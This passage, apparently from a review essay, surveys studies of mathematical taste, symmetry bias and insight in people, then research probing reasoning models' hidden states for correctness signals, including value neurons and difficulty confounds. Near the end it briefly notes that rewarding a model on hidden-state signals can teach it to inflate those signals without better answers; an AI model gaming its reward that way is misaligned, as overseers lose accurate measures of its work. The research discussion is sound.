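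Only 32% of the mathematicians rated this proof above the midpoint of the aesthetic scale, and 60% rated it below, although the editors of the collection had called it "simply the best". The mathematicians fell into three clusters: 51 found the proof beautiful, precise, useful and uncomplicated; 25 found it useful but little else; and 36 rated it low on everything. Neither research area nor career stage explained the differences.

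Social influence may be part of the explanation. Sa and colleagues describe a 2020 repeat of the study, in which Inglis and Aberdein told half of 203 mathematicians where the proof came from. Pure mathematicians who were told the source gave the proof higher aesthetic ratings than those who were not. Applied mathematicians, among whom Erdős's book is probably less famous, showed no such difference. Since everyone read the same proof, its reputation must have caused the higher ratings.

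Sa and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came partly from the rating scale, because two people can rank proofs in the same order and still differ over how beautiful a proof must be to earn a 4. They therefore asked 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British mathematics students to choose the more beautiful equation in a pair. Each participant judged 20 pairs drawn from a set of 20 equations. The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each equation a score. If one equation scores d higher than another, the model predicts that judges will prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d). The British mathematicians' judgements gave Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, a score of 2.39 and Pythagoras's theorem 0.76. With this difference of 1.63, the model predicts that they would prefer Euler's identity about 84% of the time.

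To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly drew two sets of 12 people from the same group and compared the scores each set produced. The correlation averaged between 0.70 and 0.72 in all three groups. Scores also agreed across groups, with a correlation of 0.85 between British and Chinese mathematicians and 0.78 between British mathematicians and students. All three groups ranked Euler's identity first. In a further study, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs in pairs, and agreement was slightly lower, at 0.64.

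Students with no research experience shared much of the mathematicians' taste in equations, which counts against Hardy's view that such taste takes exceptional skill. Shorter equations also scored higher. For the British mathematicians, ten extra characters went with a 0.89 drop in score, almost a quarter of the whole range. The pattern was similar among the British students but not statistically significant among the Chinese mathematicians. Counting the symbols in an equation is very different from asking whether a reader would call a whole proof simple, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier survey.

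The agreement is between averages across a dozen people, which smooth out individual taste. Individual ratings are less consistent, even when the same person rates the same equations twice. Sa and colleagues took their equations from a brain-imaging study by Semir Zeki and others, in which 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations and then rated them again in the scanner two to three weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61.

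Johnson and Steinerberger (2019), in *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, found the same contrast between groups and individuals in lay people. They recruited about 300 people online for each of three studies and showed them four short arguments, such as Gauss's trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100. In the first study, participants rated how similar each argument was to each of four landscape paintings. The group averages were highly reliable, but a typical participant's ranking of the pairs correlated at only 0.22 with everyone else's. In the second study, which used piano music instead of paintings, the correlation was 0.09. In the third, participants rated the arguments on ten qualities, and elegance predicted beauty far better than any of the others. This explains less than it might seem to, because "elegant" is close to a synonym for "beautiful". Profundity and clarity added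 a little, mainly among participants who had studied higher mathematics.

Together, the studies support a modest version of Hardy's claim, that mathematicians share a sense of taste, though it varies a great deal from person to person and reputation has some influence on it. A shared taste can still be wrong. For example, several strong Go programs misjudged encircled groups in the same way, so comparing their judgements with each other would not have revealed the error.

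### Beauty and the feeling of understanding

In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) tested Rota's account more directly. They gave 146 second-year mathematics students Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain all the numbers between 0 and 1. Given any list of these numbers, Cantor constructs a number that differs from the first entry in its first decimal place, from the second in its second, and so on, so the new number can't be on the list. Many mathematicians regard the proof as a model of beauty. The students rated it on four aesthetic adjectives ("ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking") and said how well they understood it. They then took a 12-question comprehension test and summarised the proof in 40 words or fewer, and doctoral students compared the summaries in pairs.

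Students' aesthetic ratings of the proof had a correlation of 0.24 with how well they thought they understood it. The correlations with their test scores (0.06) and the quality of their summaries (−0.02) were not distinguishable from zero. The test was a reasonable measure of understanding, because its scores correlated with the quality of the summaries (0.62) and with final course results (0.57). Students who did better on the test and summary also rated the proof as more precise, so ratings of precision, unlike ratings of beauty, reflected what the students had understood.

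Students' felt understanding predicted their tested understanding fairly well, with a correlation of 0.48. Perceived beauty seems to be related to the part of felt understanding that test performance does not explain. This may be because a pleasing or impressive proof makes students feel that they have understood it, an explanation Inglis (2026) also gives in *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)*. Alternatively, students who like this area of mathematics may give generous ratings for both beauty and understanding. If the first explanation is right, a student who relied on felt understanding to decide whether to reread a proof would sometimes stop too early.

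The correlation of 0.24 is small and accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The study used one proof with students new to the subject, so it would be hasty to conclude that beauty and understanding are unrelated for experts. Rota could reply that a comprehension test measures something shallower than enlightenment. Kinnear and Inglis anticipated this and looked separately at the six questions that required students to apply the proof's ideas to new cases, where the correlation with aesthetic ratings was only 0.13. They had also told the students that the proof was correct, so the study can't show whether beauty makes people accept a false one.

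### Symmetry taken for correctness

Experimenters have to vary appearance and correctness separately to find out whether a pleasing appearance can change a judgement of correctness. Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, did this with sums made of dots. Participants saw two patterns of dots and a third that was supposed to contain their total, and had to decide quickly whether the sum was right. The dots formed symmetrical patterns in some sums but not in others.

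Participants accepted more of the symmetrical sums, both correct and incorrect. If symmetry had only made the dots easier to count, people would have accepted more of the correct sums and rejected more of the incorrect ones. The result suggests that they took symmetry itself as a sign of correctness. In this experiment symmetry was unrelated to correctness, because the researchers had made correct and incorrect sums symmetrical alike. As with the cue that is right 90% of the time, this bias does the most harm when most of the sums are wrong.

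People see fewer dots in a symmetrical arrangement than in a random one, a known illusion used in a 2026 brain-recording study, *Late cortical dynamics mediate numerosity illusions induced by symmetry* (*Communications Biology*). Symmetry in the addition experiment might therefore have changed how many dots participants saw as well as how right the sum felt. But if the illusion reduces the apparent number of dots in all three patterns by the same proportion, a correct sum still looks correct, so the illusion can't easily explain why people accepted more of the correct sums. It could make wrong sums look a little closer to right.

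This is the clearest example of people following a cue when it conflicts with correctness. However, the mathematics was very easy and done under time pressure, and someone with a minute could count the dots.

### Sudden solutions

Other experiments study the feeling of rightness that comes with a sudden solution, which psychologists call insight. In a typical task, participants see three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and look for a fourth that forms a compound with each (here, "apple"). They then report whether their answer came suddenly or through step-by-step analysis.

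Carola Salvi and colleagues found in 2016 that answers people reported as insights were correct more often than answers they reached analytically. According to the summary in *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles*, this held for anagrams, picture puzzles, fragmented line drawings and problems about finding what links three words. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* gives figures from more than 400 people. On the three-word problems, 63% of insight answers were correct on average, compared with 38% of analytic answers. The figures were 38% and 19% on a second puzzle, which also involved finding what links three items, and 63% and 34% on a third.

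The feeling therefore helped predict which answers were right, but the chance that an insight was right varied between puzzles. Most insights on the second puzzle were wrong, and they were right no more often than analytic answers on the first. Someone who had learned to trust insights on the easier puzzles would have been overconfident on the harder one, even though insights were right more often than analytic answers on both.

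Salvi and colleagues offered an explanation that depends less on the feeling itself. Insight answers enter consciousness all at once, after the unconscious work is complete, so a person who runs out of time before then has nothing to submit. Analysis produces partial results along the way, which a person facing a deadline can submit as guesses. Such guesses would lower the accuracy of analytic answers even if the feeling of insight did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People also classify their answers after giving them, so they may be more willing to report an insight when they already feel sure.

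The feeling of being close to a solution can also mislead. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, contrast Salvi's result with earlier work by Janet Metcalfe, whose participants often gave plausible but wrong answers while reporting that they felt very close to the solution. They suggest that the results may differ because the tasks were different, or because Salvi's participants chose between two labels while Metcalfe's rated their feeling on a scale. Metcalfe's finding is closer to the failure Poincaré described, except that her participants' wrong answers tended to be inelegant.

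The feeling of insight evidently depends on how an answer arrives, including on help that the solver does not know about. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, participants received hints that they could not report afterwards. The odds that they described a correct solution as an insight were 1.87 times as high with a true hint as without a hint. They also described quick solutions as insights more often than slow ones.

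Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether an "aha" feeling about one thing can make something else seem true. Participants read factual claims in which one word was an anagram, and rated how true each claim was. They gave higher ratings when they had solved the anagram, even if the claim was false, and the effect was stronger when solving it had given them an "aha" feeling. Unscrambling a word provides no evidence for the claim that contains it, so participants seem to have transferred the feeling of being right from the word to the claim. But the experimenters could not control who solved which anagram, so some claims may have had easier anagrams and also been easier to believe.

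### Processing fluency

Rolf Reber and others explain results like these by processing fluency, which is how easily the mind takes in or works through something. In their account, some things are easier to process than others because they are, for example, symmetrical, familiar or clearly presented. People experience this ease as a mildly pleasant feeling, usually without noticing its source. When they then judge another quality of the object, such as its beauty or correctness, they take the feeling as evidence.

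Treating fluency, the ease of processing a statement, as a sign of truth can be a sensible shortcut. Statements people have met many times are more often true than statements they have never met, and a line of algebra that follows a known pattern is less likely to contain a slip. The shortcut fails when a statement is easy to process for reasons unrelated to its truth. People tend to rate a statement as truer merely because they have seen it before, which psychologists often explain by fluency too. Johnson and Steinerberger suggest a related substitution, in which people replace the hard question of how likely an explanation is with the easier question of how lovely it is.

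Fluency fits several findings about mathematical beauty. Shorter equations scored higher in the British groups. Sa and colleagues also describe a study by Gregor Hayn-Leichsenring and others in which mathematics students and other students sorted 64 equations by beauty, and both groups preferred the ones they already knew. *A Definition of Mathematical Beauty and Its History* (2012) similarly describes an ugly proof as one whose reader can check each step and become convinced of the result, but gets no pleasure from it because they cannot grasp the whole.

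That last point also shows that conviction and pleasure do not always occur together. Fluency does not easily explain some of the other evidence. If ease alone made proofs beautiful, the survey of 255 mathematicians should have found a positive correlation between "simple" and "beautiful" and a negative one between "difficult" and "beautiful", but it found neither. Perhaps ease matters most when the reader expected difficulty, which would fit Hardy's view that unexpectedness is one of the marks of beauty. On the present evidence, fluency explains hasty judgements about simple material well but only partly explains experts' taste in proofs.

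### A taste learned from success

Fluency explains how a feeling can influence a verdict, but not why physicists or mathematicians come to prefer one kind of theory to another. In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher of science James McAllister proposed an explanation, which he called the aesthetic induction. On this account, scientists notice which theories succeed and over time come to find the features of those theories beautiful. They then favour new theories with the same features. This is a human version of the process described in the theory of RLVR, in which external results shape an internal standard that then guides work whose results are not yet known.

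Under the aesthetic induction, scientists' taste lags behind new theories because it reflects the theories that have succeeded so far. McAllister used this lag to explain scientific revolutions, in which a theory with unfamiliar features succeeds although it conflicts with established taste, and scientists have to give up their old standards to accept it. They come to find the new theory beautiful only later.

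Kinnear and Inglis recall that the first reactions to Cantor's proof about numbers between 0 and 1 were very mixed, and that his contemporary Leopold Kronecker was hostile to his work in general. Mathematicians now present the proof as a prime example of beauty. They may have come to admire it because its method proved so useful. But they have also taught it to generations of students, and people tend to like what they have met often. The experiment that revealed a proof's source to half of its readers showed that prestige can also raise aesthetic ratings. Separating these causes would require features of proofs that were successful but rare, or common but unsuccessful. The same difficulty arises for reasoning models, which are trained on an enormous number of admired proofs before any verifier rewards them. A preference for certain kinds of argument might come entirely from that earlier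 training rather than from RLVR.

The philosopher Cain Todd raises a different objection. If scientists call theories beautiful because similar theories have fitted the evidence, then their judgements are really about evidence, and calling them aesthetic is misleading. This matters more for the philosophy of beauty than for the reliability of the judgements. A standard formed on past successes will help only as long as future successes resemble them, whether it is called aesthetic or evidential.

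The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that this condition has failed in fundamental physics. Paul Dirac wrote that beauty in equations matters more than agreement with experiment, and Hossenfelder thinks too many physicists have taken this attitude. They have preferred theories that are simple, elegant and "natural", which roughly means free of unexplained very large or very small numbers, although nothing guarantees that undiscovered laws have these qualities. Supersymmetry, which gives every known kind of particle a partner, appealed to many physicists partly for these reasons. Physicists have not found the partners they expected at the Large Hadron Collider.

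Defenders of beauty can reply that theorists must choose what to work on before the data arrive, and that a taste formed on successful theories is better than choosing at random. This is reasonable, but experiments in this part of physics can take decades, so a mistaken taste can guide much work before evidence corrects it. The famous cases in which beauty led to the truth are also a biased sample, because people retell them and forget most of the beautiful theories that failed. So Hossenfelder's criticism applies more strongly to treating beauty as evidence for a theory than to using it to decide which theories to test.

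### From people to models

When a mathematician reports that a proof feels wrong, their explanation may be mistaken, but there is little doubt that they felt something. With a language model, researchers have to infer a comparable signal from hidden states, output probabilities or behaviour. The "aha" moments in some models' chains of thought are not conclusive evidence of such a signal, because a model trained on many accounts of human discovery can produce these phrases whatever is happening inside it. These experiments do not require a model to have feelings, and they provide no evidence that it does.

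The idea of fluency applies to language models more easily than the feeling does. Its nearest equivalent is the probability that a model assigns to text, which is high for familiar wording and standard steps. A model might treat a predictable solution as a correct one, much as the participants did with symmetrical dots. The dot experiment can't show that any model does this, but it suggests a test in which researchers vary the style and correctness of solutions independently and check whether the model accepts more of the fluent ones, both among correct solutions and among incorrect ones.

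Some evidence suggests that models can also learn a taste that people struggle to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected real judgements of quality in seven fields. For mathematics, these included votes on a question-and-answer site and decisions about which contributions to accept into a library of computer-checked proofs. They tried to predict the judgements with programs and written criteria, and then with a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgements. Depending on the task, between 8% and 26% of the predictable preference in mathematics was captured by the trained model but not by the written criteria. They do not claim that this remainder is tacit knowledge, since they mainly rule out other explanations. Their model also learned from human preferences, whereas RLVR rewards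 only right answers, so a model trained by RLVR might not acquire the same taste.

The largest gap in the human evidence concerns expertise. The experiments that varied a feeling or a cue separately from the truth used short, easy tasks, mostly with people who were not mathematicians. The studies of mathematicians used equations and proofs that were almost all correct. None of them gave mathematicians a mixture of elegant and clumsy proofs, some with a hidden error, and measured how often elegance led them to miss it. Such an experiment would be much closer to the "smell" test that mathematicians apply to AI-written proofs. It would be hard to run, because each expert can read only a few proofs carefully and can't judge a second version of a proof without being influenced by the first. A model can judge thousands of proofs without remembering earlier versions, while researchers record and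 alter its hidden states.

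## Reading correctness from a model's hidden states

If a reasoning model represents how well its solution is going, a probe should detect some trace of this in its hidden states. Probe results are mainly evidence about the first of the five claims, that the model contains a quality signal.

### Probes at intermediate answers

A long chain of thought often contains several proposed answers, and researchers can test whether the model's hidden state at each one predicts the answer's correctness. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes at these points in four steps.

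1. They divided each chain of thought into chunks, starting a new one wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
2. A second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, picked out the answer in each chunk and compared it with the reference answer. The researchers merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest one that had an answer.
3. They recorded the reasoning model's last-layer hidden state at the final token of each chunk.
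4. They trained a small network to predict from this hidden state whether the chunk's answer was correct.

For 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the chosen probe was a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, so information about correctness is easy to extract.

Five of the six models were distilled, meaning DeepSeek had trained ordinary models to copy reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Only the sixth, QwQ-32B, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (harder competition problems), the AIME, and a collection of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

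For the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probes had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on the AIME and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. Probes generally did better on larger models. The probe for a 32-billion-parameter model scored above 0.9 on the AIME, although that test contained only 104 answers to 25 problems.

The probes were also fairly well calibrated. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of answers that were right, measured over groups of predictions with similar probabilities. It was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations and never above 0.14. But a low calibration error does not make a probe useful. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B had a calibration error of only 0.03 and classified 83% of answers correctly, but it labelled nearly every answer as correct, including nearly all the wrong ones.

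Hidden states from earlier in a chunk also predicted whether the coming answer would be correct. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on MATH, probe accuracy peaked at 79%, and was about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk and 10 points lower halfway. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 77% of the answers in the training data were correct, so a rule that approved every answer would have matched the early probes. AUROC is more informative because such a rule scores only 0.5. AUROC also rose as the answer approached.

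### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues then estimated the effect of stopping the 8-billion-parameter Llama at the first answer to which the probe gave at least 85% confidence. On MATH, the model would have written 24% fewer tokens and solved 88.2% of the problems, compared with 88.6% when it ran to the end. With a threshold of 90%, it would have written 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a threshold of 80% at a similar output length.

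The researchers conclude that the model contains information about correctness that it fails to use efficiently. The extra text is wasteful for a user who pays by the token, but it may not have been wasteful under the reward used to train DeepSeek-R1, whose behaviour this model copied. If a correct answer gets the same reward at any length, another check carries no penalty and may occasionally catch a mistake. A model could therefore act on its quality signal and still continue well past 85% confidence. The saving also does not show that the model uses the signal at all, because it came from the researchers' stopping rule.

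### From one kind of problem to another

If a probe detects a general sense of correctness, it should work on problems unlike those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the datasets they were trained on and on other datasets. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
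| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The GSM8K probe worked almost as well on MATH, less well on the AIME, and little better than chance on logic puzzles. Part of the last drop comes from the puzzles themselves, since even a probe trained on them reached only 0.67. But that probe did as well on the AIME as one trained on AIME problems.

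Calibration transferred worse than ranking. All three probes had calibration errors between 0.25 and 0.31 on the AIME, probably because the model got so few answers right there. The published accuracy figures imply that about one in eight answers was correct, compared with 44% to 77% in the three training sets. The cue that is right 90% of the time in training failed in the same way.

Results for the other models vary too much to support a simple rule. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.87 on the AIME but only 0.55 on GSM8K, which is much easier.

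A probe may transfer poorly because the model has no common signal of correctness, only separate cues for separate kinds of problem. Or the model may have a common signal that the probe fails to isolate, because features peculiar to its training dataset predict correctness just as well. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second explanation using factual questions. They gave 11 models correct and incorrect answers and recorded the hidden state at each answer's last token. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on new questions from the same set.

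Most of this information occupied only two to eight dimensions. Within them, a simple rule did about as well as a trained probe. The rule averages the positions of the correct answers and of the incorrect ones, then assigns each new answer to the nearer average. But probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. When the researchers trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one they had left out, the probes for the five instruction-tuned models scored 0.73 to 0.91. For those models, the probe was evidently responsible for much of the original failure.

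Results on a fifth dataset, HaluEval, are harder to interpret. The TruthfulQA probes scored below chance on it, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99 and used an almost perpendicular direction in the hidden states. Cho and colleagues interpret this as a correctness signal that lies in a different direction. It could instead be a different cue, such as a pattern in how the dataset's makers wrote the wrong answers. The study also used answers supplied by the researchers, so joint training might not help as much with a model's own chains of thought.

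The same work shows that where a misconception is common, a probe on a model's hidden states can distinguish the true answer even when the model's stated judgement does not. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, measures based on the models' outputs, including their own estimates of whether an answer was true, had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.64. On ordinary factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's own estimates did about as well as a probe on its hidden states.

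### Difficulty as a rival explanation

How often a model usually solves a problem predicts quite well whether it will succeed on a new attempt. A probe might therefore predict correctness by recognising hard problems, without any information about how the current attempt is going. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) measured how well difficulty alone predicts correctness. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a difficulty score that ignored the text of the solution had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that published probes had reached.

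The reason lies in the pairs of solutions that AUROC compares. If λ is the share of pairs in which both solutions come from the same problem, then

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems).

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so it ties every pair within a problem and the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. Suppose 5% of pairs come from the same problem and the score reaches an AUROC of 0.87 on the rest. The pooled AUROC is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.87, or about 0.85, although the score contains no information about the attempt. With one attempt per problem, no pairs come from the same problem, so the pooled AUROC can't show whether a probe has any information about the attempt.

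Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that had seemed to predict success from the first four tokens of a solution. The rebuilt probe scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among solutions to the same problem, which is no better than guessing. In a separate test on two small models, information about the problem gave an AUROC of 0.83, and adding measurements from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

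These findings concern the start of a solution. Bulut leaves open whether hidden states contain more at an intermediate answer, where the model has a complete attempt to assess. The probes of Zhang and colleagues read hidden states at these answers, but their evaluation doesn't settle the question. Their MATH test for the 8-billion-parameter Llama had 3,380 answers to 491 problems, so nearly all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer came from different problems. The probe could therefore have reached its AUROC of 0.84 by detecting mostly problem difficulty, mostly correctness, or a mixture of the two.

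Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared attempts at the same question by Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token and was trained with reinforcement learning. Kirin applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on synthetic logic questions, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC across questions was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the generated tokens.

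On a further 1,164 questions, those token probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did, which suggests that much of the probe's success came from detecting how difficult the questions were. But when Kirin paired a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, which question difficulty can't explain. However, the comparison used only 73 pairs, and the advantage was largest where the incorrect attempt would commit to an answer first, so the probe may partly have detected how soon an attempt would answer. The same comparison was inconclusive on GSM8K.

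Kirin's earlier tests illustrate two other ways to overestimate a probe. One test was meant to read hidden states before the final answer, but in 56% of the logic solutions the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Another used school problems with a limit of 224 tokens, and only 60.6% of solutions counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the solutions that gave a readable answer were correct. Many of the original labels therefore recorded whether the model ran out of tokens.

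### Choosing among solutions to one problem

Another way to remove the effect of problem difficulty is to use hidden states to choose among several solutions to the same problem. Clue, a method from *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li et al., 2026), does this without training a probe. It subtracts the hidden state at the start of the reasoning from the one at the end, then checks whether the difference is closer to the average for known correct solutions or for known incorrect ones.

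The researchers tested Clue on the 2024 AIME with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A majority vote among 64 solutions gave the right answer on 56.7% of the problems, and a vote among the 16 that Clue rated highest gave 70.0%. The gain is four problems out of 30, so its exact size is uncertain. Clue was choosing among solutions to the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the gain, but the length or style of the solutions might.

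Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, applied the idea to single steps. Their probes, with fewer than 10 million parameters, matched specialised scoring models up to 810 times larger at judging steps in mathematics, planning and general-knowledge problems. This result and Kirin's paired attempts make it unlikely that hidden states contain only information about difficulty. The result also fits many researchers' experience that getting information about a model's mistakes from its internal numbers takes little compute.

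### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Some probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, so they can only estimate how likely the model is to succeed. These probes, when trained on trivia, have predicted success on other factual datasets in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They did poorly on mathematics, possibly in part because success there depends more on how the reasoning turns out.

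Xu and colleagues, whose argument from the relation between policy and value came up earlier, trained a probe to estimate value throughout a solution and then looked for the parts of the hidden state it relied on. They used temporal-difference learning, which compares each estimate with the next one. If V_t is the estimate after token t, r is the final reward and T is the last token, the errors are

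- γV_t − V_{t−1} for each token before the reward arrives;
- r − V_T at the end.

Here γ is a discount factor, set very close to 1. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors. For example, if the estimates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 and the answer turns out wrong, the errors are about +0.1, −0.3 and −0.3, and their squares add up to about 0.19. Training compares only the last estimate directly with the reward. It moves each earlier estimate towards the next one, so information about the outcome spreads backwards through the solution.

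A "neuron" in this work is one number in the hidden state. The researchers ranked the neurons by the total size of the probe's weights on each one and removed the lowest-ranked from the probe's input. The probe worked about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons as with all of them, and the researchers called the remaining neurons "value neurons". The result held in several models and for mathematics, science questions, programming and instruction following.

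The probe predicted correctness only modestly well from the question alone. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length, 0.60 for a question-only linear probe on the full hidden state, and 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. For the smallest model, question length had a higher AUROC than the value neurons on both benchmarks. The researchers reported value neurons at whichever degree of pruning worked best, which favours them slightly. After a complete solution, AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

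Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond when a solution becomes more or less likely to succeed. They estimated the value at the end of each paragraph by letting the model continue several times from there, and kept only paragraphs where the value had changed by more than 0.3. They trained a second probe to predict these changes and named its most important inputs dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. In their examples, one such neuron's activation peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips when it makes an error.

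Those examples look cleaner than the average result. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated jumps averaged 0.28 across layers. The probe was still useful in search, where using it to choose each next step from four candidates gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for random choices and 67.3% for choices based on the model's own estimate of whether a candidate was correct.

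### What happens without the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model needs its value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. They used a 7-billion-parameter model trained by RLVR, which solved 75.2% of MATH500 when intact. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of neurons chosen at random, by importance to a probe for predicting the next token, or by highest rank under Wanda, a standard pruning method. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 after each removal.

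| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Removing random neurons made little difference, but removing value neurons sharply reduced accuracy on some tasks. In layer 2, this lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Accuracy changed less on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. The researchers suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

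Some numbers in a hidden state are routinely far larger than the rest, and setting one of them to zero can disrupt later layers whatever it represents. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their value neurons overlap with such coordinates, so this disruption may help explain why removing value neurons does damage. Removing known kinds of outlier in layer 2 lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points, far less than removing value neurons did, but they did not run these controls in layers 3 and 5, where removing value neurons did the most damage. Removing neurons selected by Wanda, which uses activation size but not reward, still lowered the score by 27 points in layer 3.

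The recall tests may also differ from the reasoning tests simply because their answers are shorter. If the damage gave the model a 0.2% chance of making an unrecoverable error at each token, it would avoid such an error in 98% of 10-token answers but only 55% of 300-token solutions. A control task with long answers and no difficult reasoning, such as copying a passage, would help separate the effect of answer length from that of reasoning difficulty.

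The researchers also acknowledge that probes trained on different solutions might select different neurons. They call the interventions preliminary and say that an independent replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results. Even if these doubts were resolved, removing the neurons would show only that the model depends on them for something. Showing that it uses them as an estimate of value would require steering experiments.

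### Before and after reinforcement learning

The evidence that reinforcement learning creates the signal is weak. Zhang and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama with an ordinary chat model from the same family. The chat model's probe ranked answers much less accurately and was worse calibrated, even when they tested the distilled model on final answers alone. But they tested each probe on its own model's text, and correctness may be easier to detect in long solutions that check an answer repeatedly. The distilled model had also learned to reason by imitating another model, so the comparison does not directly test the effect of RLVR.

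Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two versions trained by RLVR in different ways, and found value neurons in all three. About 44% of the top 1% of neurons in the base model were also in the top 1% in each trained version, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The two trained versions overlapped slightly less with each other. This suggests that much of the signal existed before reinforcement learning, although coordinates that are unusually large in all three models could explain some of the overlap. The comparison does not show whether RLVR made the signal more accurate, because it covered only the neurons' locations, not how well they predicted success.

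### Hidden states as a baseline for training

GRPO uses the average reward of a group of solutions as its baseline, so it needs many solutions to every problem. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group average with a linear probe on the model's hidden states. The method, POISE, samples two solutions to each problem and predicts the baseline for one from the hidden states of the other. A baseline that depended on the solution being rewarded would distort the update, for example by cancelling part of the reward for features associated with success. Without this safeguard, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 40.7%, compared with 50.1% for the full method.

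In a larger test with equal computation, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.1% across 17 benchmarks when trained with POISE and 56.8% when trained with DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO that used eight solutions per problem. A second model scored 49.9% with POISE and 48.0% with DAPO.

The probe learns to predict the reward of a different solution to the same problem, so it estimates how often the model solves that problem. POISE needs this measure of difficulty, although difficulty undermines other probing results. Choi and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy stayed about the same while the model changed, but they refitted the probe at every step. The information therefore remained available throughout training, but the model may have changed how it represented it. POISE also never rewards the model for a high prediction from the probe. Methods that use hidden-state signals as the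 reward can train the model to raise those signals without improving its answers.

### Information without use

Even a probe that predicts correctness within a problem may be detecting something else that correlates with correctness. One candidate is familiarity, because models have probably seen many public mathematics problems, or close copies, in training and are more likely to solve those. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) measured familiarity by the probability a model assigns to a problem's wording. A difficulty probe on hidden states predicted the robustness of the model's answers better than this measure did, so familiar wording alone could not explain the probe's success. But a model may have seen a differently worded version of a problem in training, which this measure would miss.

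A more basic limit is that a network can contain information merely because its input does, as the agents trained on video games illustrated. Kirin trained a language model to predict success from the same 48 tokens, and that model did about as well as the probe, so much of what the probe found was available in the words themselves. That information might be a sign of hesitation or an awkward first step, and the reasoning model need not have represented it as a judgement of its own work.

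A model may represent solution quality even when a probe predicts it poorly. The representation may be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or at a layer or token the researchers did not read. So if a probe trained on arithmetic fails on logic puzzles, that doesn't prove the model judges the two by separate standards.

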